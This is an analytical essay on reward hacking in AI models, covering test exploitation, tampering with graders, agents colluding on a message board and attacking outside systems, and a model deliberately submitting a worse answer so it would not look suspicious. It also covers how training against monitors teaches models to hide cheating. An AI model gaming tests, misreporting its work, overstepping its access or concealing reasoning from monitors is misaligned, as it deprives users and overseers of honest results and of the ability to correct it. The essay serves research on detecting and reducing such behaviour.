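A later experiment suggests that the damage doesn't always spread so far. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, that Anthropic researchers trained in 2026 on the most easily cheated tasks they could find. It cheated readily on anything that resembled a graded task, but it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, just as an ordinary Claude model would. It would do these things only if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. It isn't clear why this model's misbehaviour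 stayed within graded tasks when the 2025 model's did not.

### One model, three scores

There is strong evidence that commercial models exploit flawed tests. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026).

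| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a reliable measure of the model's ability, but they show how much the estimate depends on how the selector scores cheating. If a developer counted cheating as success rather than failure, it would think the model could handle tasks at least 24 times as long.

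In one of METR's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol used its early submissions to find out what a hidden set of tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. In both cases the model was looking for information, which is more like stealing an exam paper than tampering with the mark. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey by Rogero (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, lists similar cases. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking and then looked for the answers online. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times in the runs that Anthropic documented.

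Models also try to alter the scoring process, though the evidence is thinner. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model could write the function used to check its answer, and the grader passed any answer whose function ran without an error. After the model learned this in training, 49.8% of its responses combined a wrong answer with a check that always passed. This setup is close to letting a model grade itself, which similarly inflated scores in Africa and Ting's experiment.

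In the clearest case outside a deliberately weakened experiment, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill in July 2026 attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices preparing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents had been using an unapproved message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigators read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and found that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it.

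These agents were inclined to tamper, and some tried to change the records of their own actions. The investigators did not see any of them alter the transcripts OpenAI relied on. The investigation covered only one week and only the agents' behaviour, so it can't show how common such attempts are elsewhere.

Some agents also ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. This does not fit the simplest picture of a reward-seeking agent, which would care only about its own score and have no reason to help others. These agents may have been pursuing a shared goal of beating the test, or following habits of cooperation from training.

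### Does any model want the score?

Testing whether a model pursues reward as an end is hard, because a model seeking a high score and one trying to do what its developer intended behave identically whenever the grader is right. They behave differently only if the grader rewards something the developer didn't intend. Simply telling a model that such a conflict exists doesn't work well, since a capable model may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

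*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models seek reward by changing what they believe. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so a model that consistently uses the one it believes the grader prefers is probably trying to please the grader. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

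They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other believed the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader was thought to reward finishing | Broke promise if grader was thought to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
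|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The last column compares the chance of breaking the promise with the chance of keeping it, so 87% counts as 87 to 13. Beliefs about the grader barely mattered early in training but had a very large effect later. The same trend appeared in varying strength across 14 sets of coding tasks, while preferences among users, leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues found that another model that had learned to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

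This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement can make a language model care about its grader, but it does not show that any model pursues reward as an end. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader rewards, whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. The versions of o3 they tested also had no safety training, unlike the model OpenAI released. The promise test does not settle Turner's prediction, because the grader the model followed was rewarding it for finishing its task.

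Hacker Opus comes closer, since it would abandon its usual refusals when a grader was visible, but Anthropic had set out to make such a model. Among models on sale, exploitation of flawed tests is widespread, and some models have tried to alter scoring. There are also signs that models on sale attend to graders, which may or may not amount to a goal.

### Why training doesn't remove reward-seeking

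Selection can't remove a reward-seeking model when graders are right, because it scores as well as one that shares its developer's aims, and it scores better when graders are wrong. Suppose a grader wrongly fails honest work on 2% of tasks, and only reward-seekers, which have studied the grader, pass those tasks. If training kept copies of models in proportion to their scores, reward-seekers would grow from 1% of the population to half in about 227 rounds. Real training adjusts one model instead of sorting a population, but it also favors reward-seeking.

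Cheating on tests has a larger advantage on difficult tasks. Many developers use a method called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares each attempt with the group:

adjustment for an attempt = its reward − the group's average reward.

Some training methods compare several attempts at the same task by subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward, and some versions then rescale the result. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming task, and a pass earns 1 point. If 15 honest attempts fail and one attempt passes by cheating, the average is 1/16. Before any rescaling, the cheating attempt gets an adjustment of +0.94 and each honest one gets −0.06. If the honest attempts also pass, the average is 1 and cheating gains nothing. Training therefore strengthens cheating most on tasks that the model can't yet do honestly. If a task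 is faulty and nobody can do it honestly, only cheating is rewarded.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

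In one experiment, giving models goals that rule out cheating, as the design argument recommends, did not stop them from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model to follow a written constitution with five rules, including "Never Game an Evaluation". They then trained it by reinforcement on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. They measured cheating on problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Reinforcement training raised the original model's cheating rate on one set of these problems from 3% to 38%, and the models with a constitution learned to cheat too. Continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating.

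The constitution had some effect, since models trained with it still cheated less than the original model on written tasks unlike those in training. But on one set of programming problems, they cheated about as often as the original even before training rewarded cheating. They had learned the rule but did not apply it everywhere, so the later training had some cheating to reinforce. An agent that judged every action by a settled goal of not cheating would never have made those first attempts.

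Telling a model not to cheat is even less effective. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which models cheated in 80% of attempts. The rate was 95% when they were asked to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when they were asked not to reward hack. The differences may be noise, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

Habits can also pass from one model to its successors. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT began mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI traced this to a grader that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality but also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI used some of those answers to train newer models, which inherited the habit. A habit of cheating could pass down in the same way, and it may be harder to notice in the training data than mentions of goblins.

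Rogero gives a more serious example from the months before the Hugging Face attack. For over two months, OpenAI's models misused one of its internal systems, at first to exchange messages. The company discovered this only when the system crashed. It closed the gaps and kept training the same models, which soon found another way to communicate. Rogero concludes that training had been reinforcing the search for exploits. He is probably right if the misuse helped the models score well, but nobody has published a comparison with models that never had the opportunity to misuse the system.

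### Penalties and hidden cheating

Developers can penalise only the cheating they find. Suppose a model cheats 1,000 times, openly in 900 cases and covertly in 100. A monitor catches 90% of the open cases and 20% of the concealed ones, and training rewards the remaining 90 open and 80 concealed cheats. Monitoring has reduced the number of rewarded cheats from 1,000 to 170, but the concealed share of them has risen from 10% to 47%. If the next model cheats in those proportions, the same monitor will catch 57% of its cheating, down from 83%.

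Several findings suggest that training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its cheating. Models that reason in writing before they answer often state their plans to cheat, so a monitor can read their reasoning to detect it. When researchers at OpenAI used such a monitor to set the reward, the model learned to leave its plans out of its reasoning and continued to cheat. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models trained against a judge learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to notice, or to impersonate it.

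Concealment can also arise without a penalty aimed at it. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution than of the cheating by the original model. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic safety report in which the company's Claude Mythos model, having gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to make cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. Greenblatt adds that they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

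Some newer methods try to avoid rewarding concealment. The method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* uses a monitor to control how the model learns from suspect attempts, without changing the reward. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a training constraint suppressed cheating and kept the accuracy gains, without anyone needing to detect the cheating. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe training models to admit when a misleading hint has influenced their answer. Those models still learned to exploit the hints, but almost always said so. These results all come from small experiments, and a developer would need to know that they hold for a model that can recognise the method.

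### The developers' case

Developers can reply that they are finding the cheating and training it away. METR partly agrees. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and that OpenAI had detected incidents inside the company and shared them. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR also gave OpenAI credit for not training against the model's written reasoning, because this leaves the model with less pressure to hide its intentions. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

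METR also tested Anthropic's monitoring by having a METR researcher act as a misbehaving AI for several weeks. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But a monitor that could read the researcher's notes would have detected the plan almost immediately, and the most advanced models still need written reasoning for hard tasks.

The latest results are the strongest part of the case. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models.

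| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures come from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, which reports that the test used 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places and that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. In June, an OpenAI model had the highest cheating rate that METR had found among public models on its test software. Six months later, another OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. Because the tests differ, these results don't establish a decline, but they are consistent with successful retraining. The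 wide gap between companies also suggests that making models more capable does not inevitably make them cheat. Rogero found that earlier studies disagreed on whether stronger models cheat more.

A low rate could also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests or to cheat in ways that testers miss. METR warned in June that it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, according to OpenAI, the written reasoning of an earlier Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6. A monitor may therefore be less likely to notice if GPT-6.2 Astra hides its cheating, though this does not show that it does.

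Detection is also slow at this scale. After finding that Claude models had attacked real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic used an AI agent to search for similar cases. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found another incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing its findings, but further training could have reinforced whatever that model had learned during the seven months before the incident was found.

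### What customers can see

Market selection works well against the classic wirehead, which sets its reward to the maximum and stops working. Customers would notice within minutes that they were paying for a product that did nothing, and the developer would replace it.

A model that does useful work and cheats only where checks are weak is much harder to remove. Suppose two models each complete 70 of 100 tasks, but one reports its 30 failures and the other reports success on every task. A customer who checks a tenth of the results will catch about three of the false reports, so the dishonest model will appear to have completed 97 tasks and the honest one 70. The honest model will look better only if the customer counts each false report caught as more than nine extra failures.

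Real users encounter this kind of cheating. Rogero cites a study in which the research organisation Transluce examined records of people using AI to write software. The study found high rates of models overstating their success or weakening the processes meant to check them, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. Such behaviour annoys users, which gives developers a commercial reason to reduce it, but users can only complain about failures they discover.

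Published test scores influence customers too, and models can cheat on those tests. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known set of software problems. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful attempts had found a known solution instead of working one out. The reviewer may have made mistakes, but if the figure is even roughly right, a customer choosing by that score would partly have been selecting for skill at finding existing answers. Independent rates such as Gray Swan's let customers select against cheating, if they read them and care more about honesty than about price or speed.
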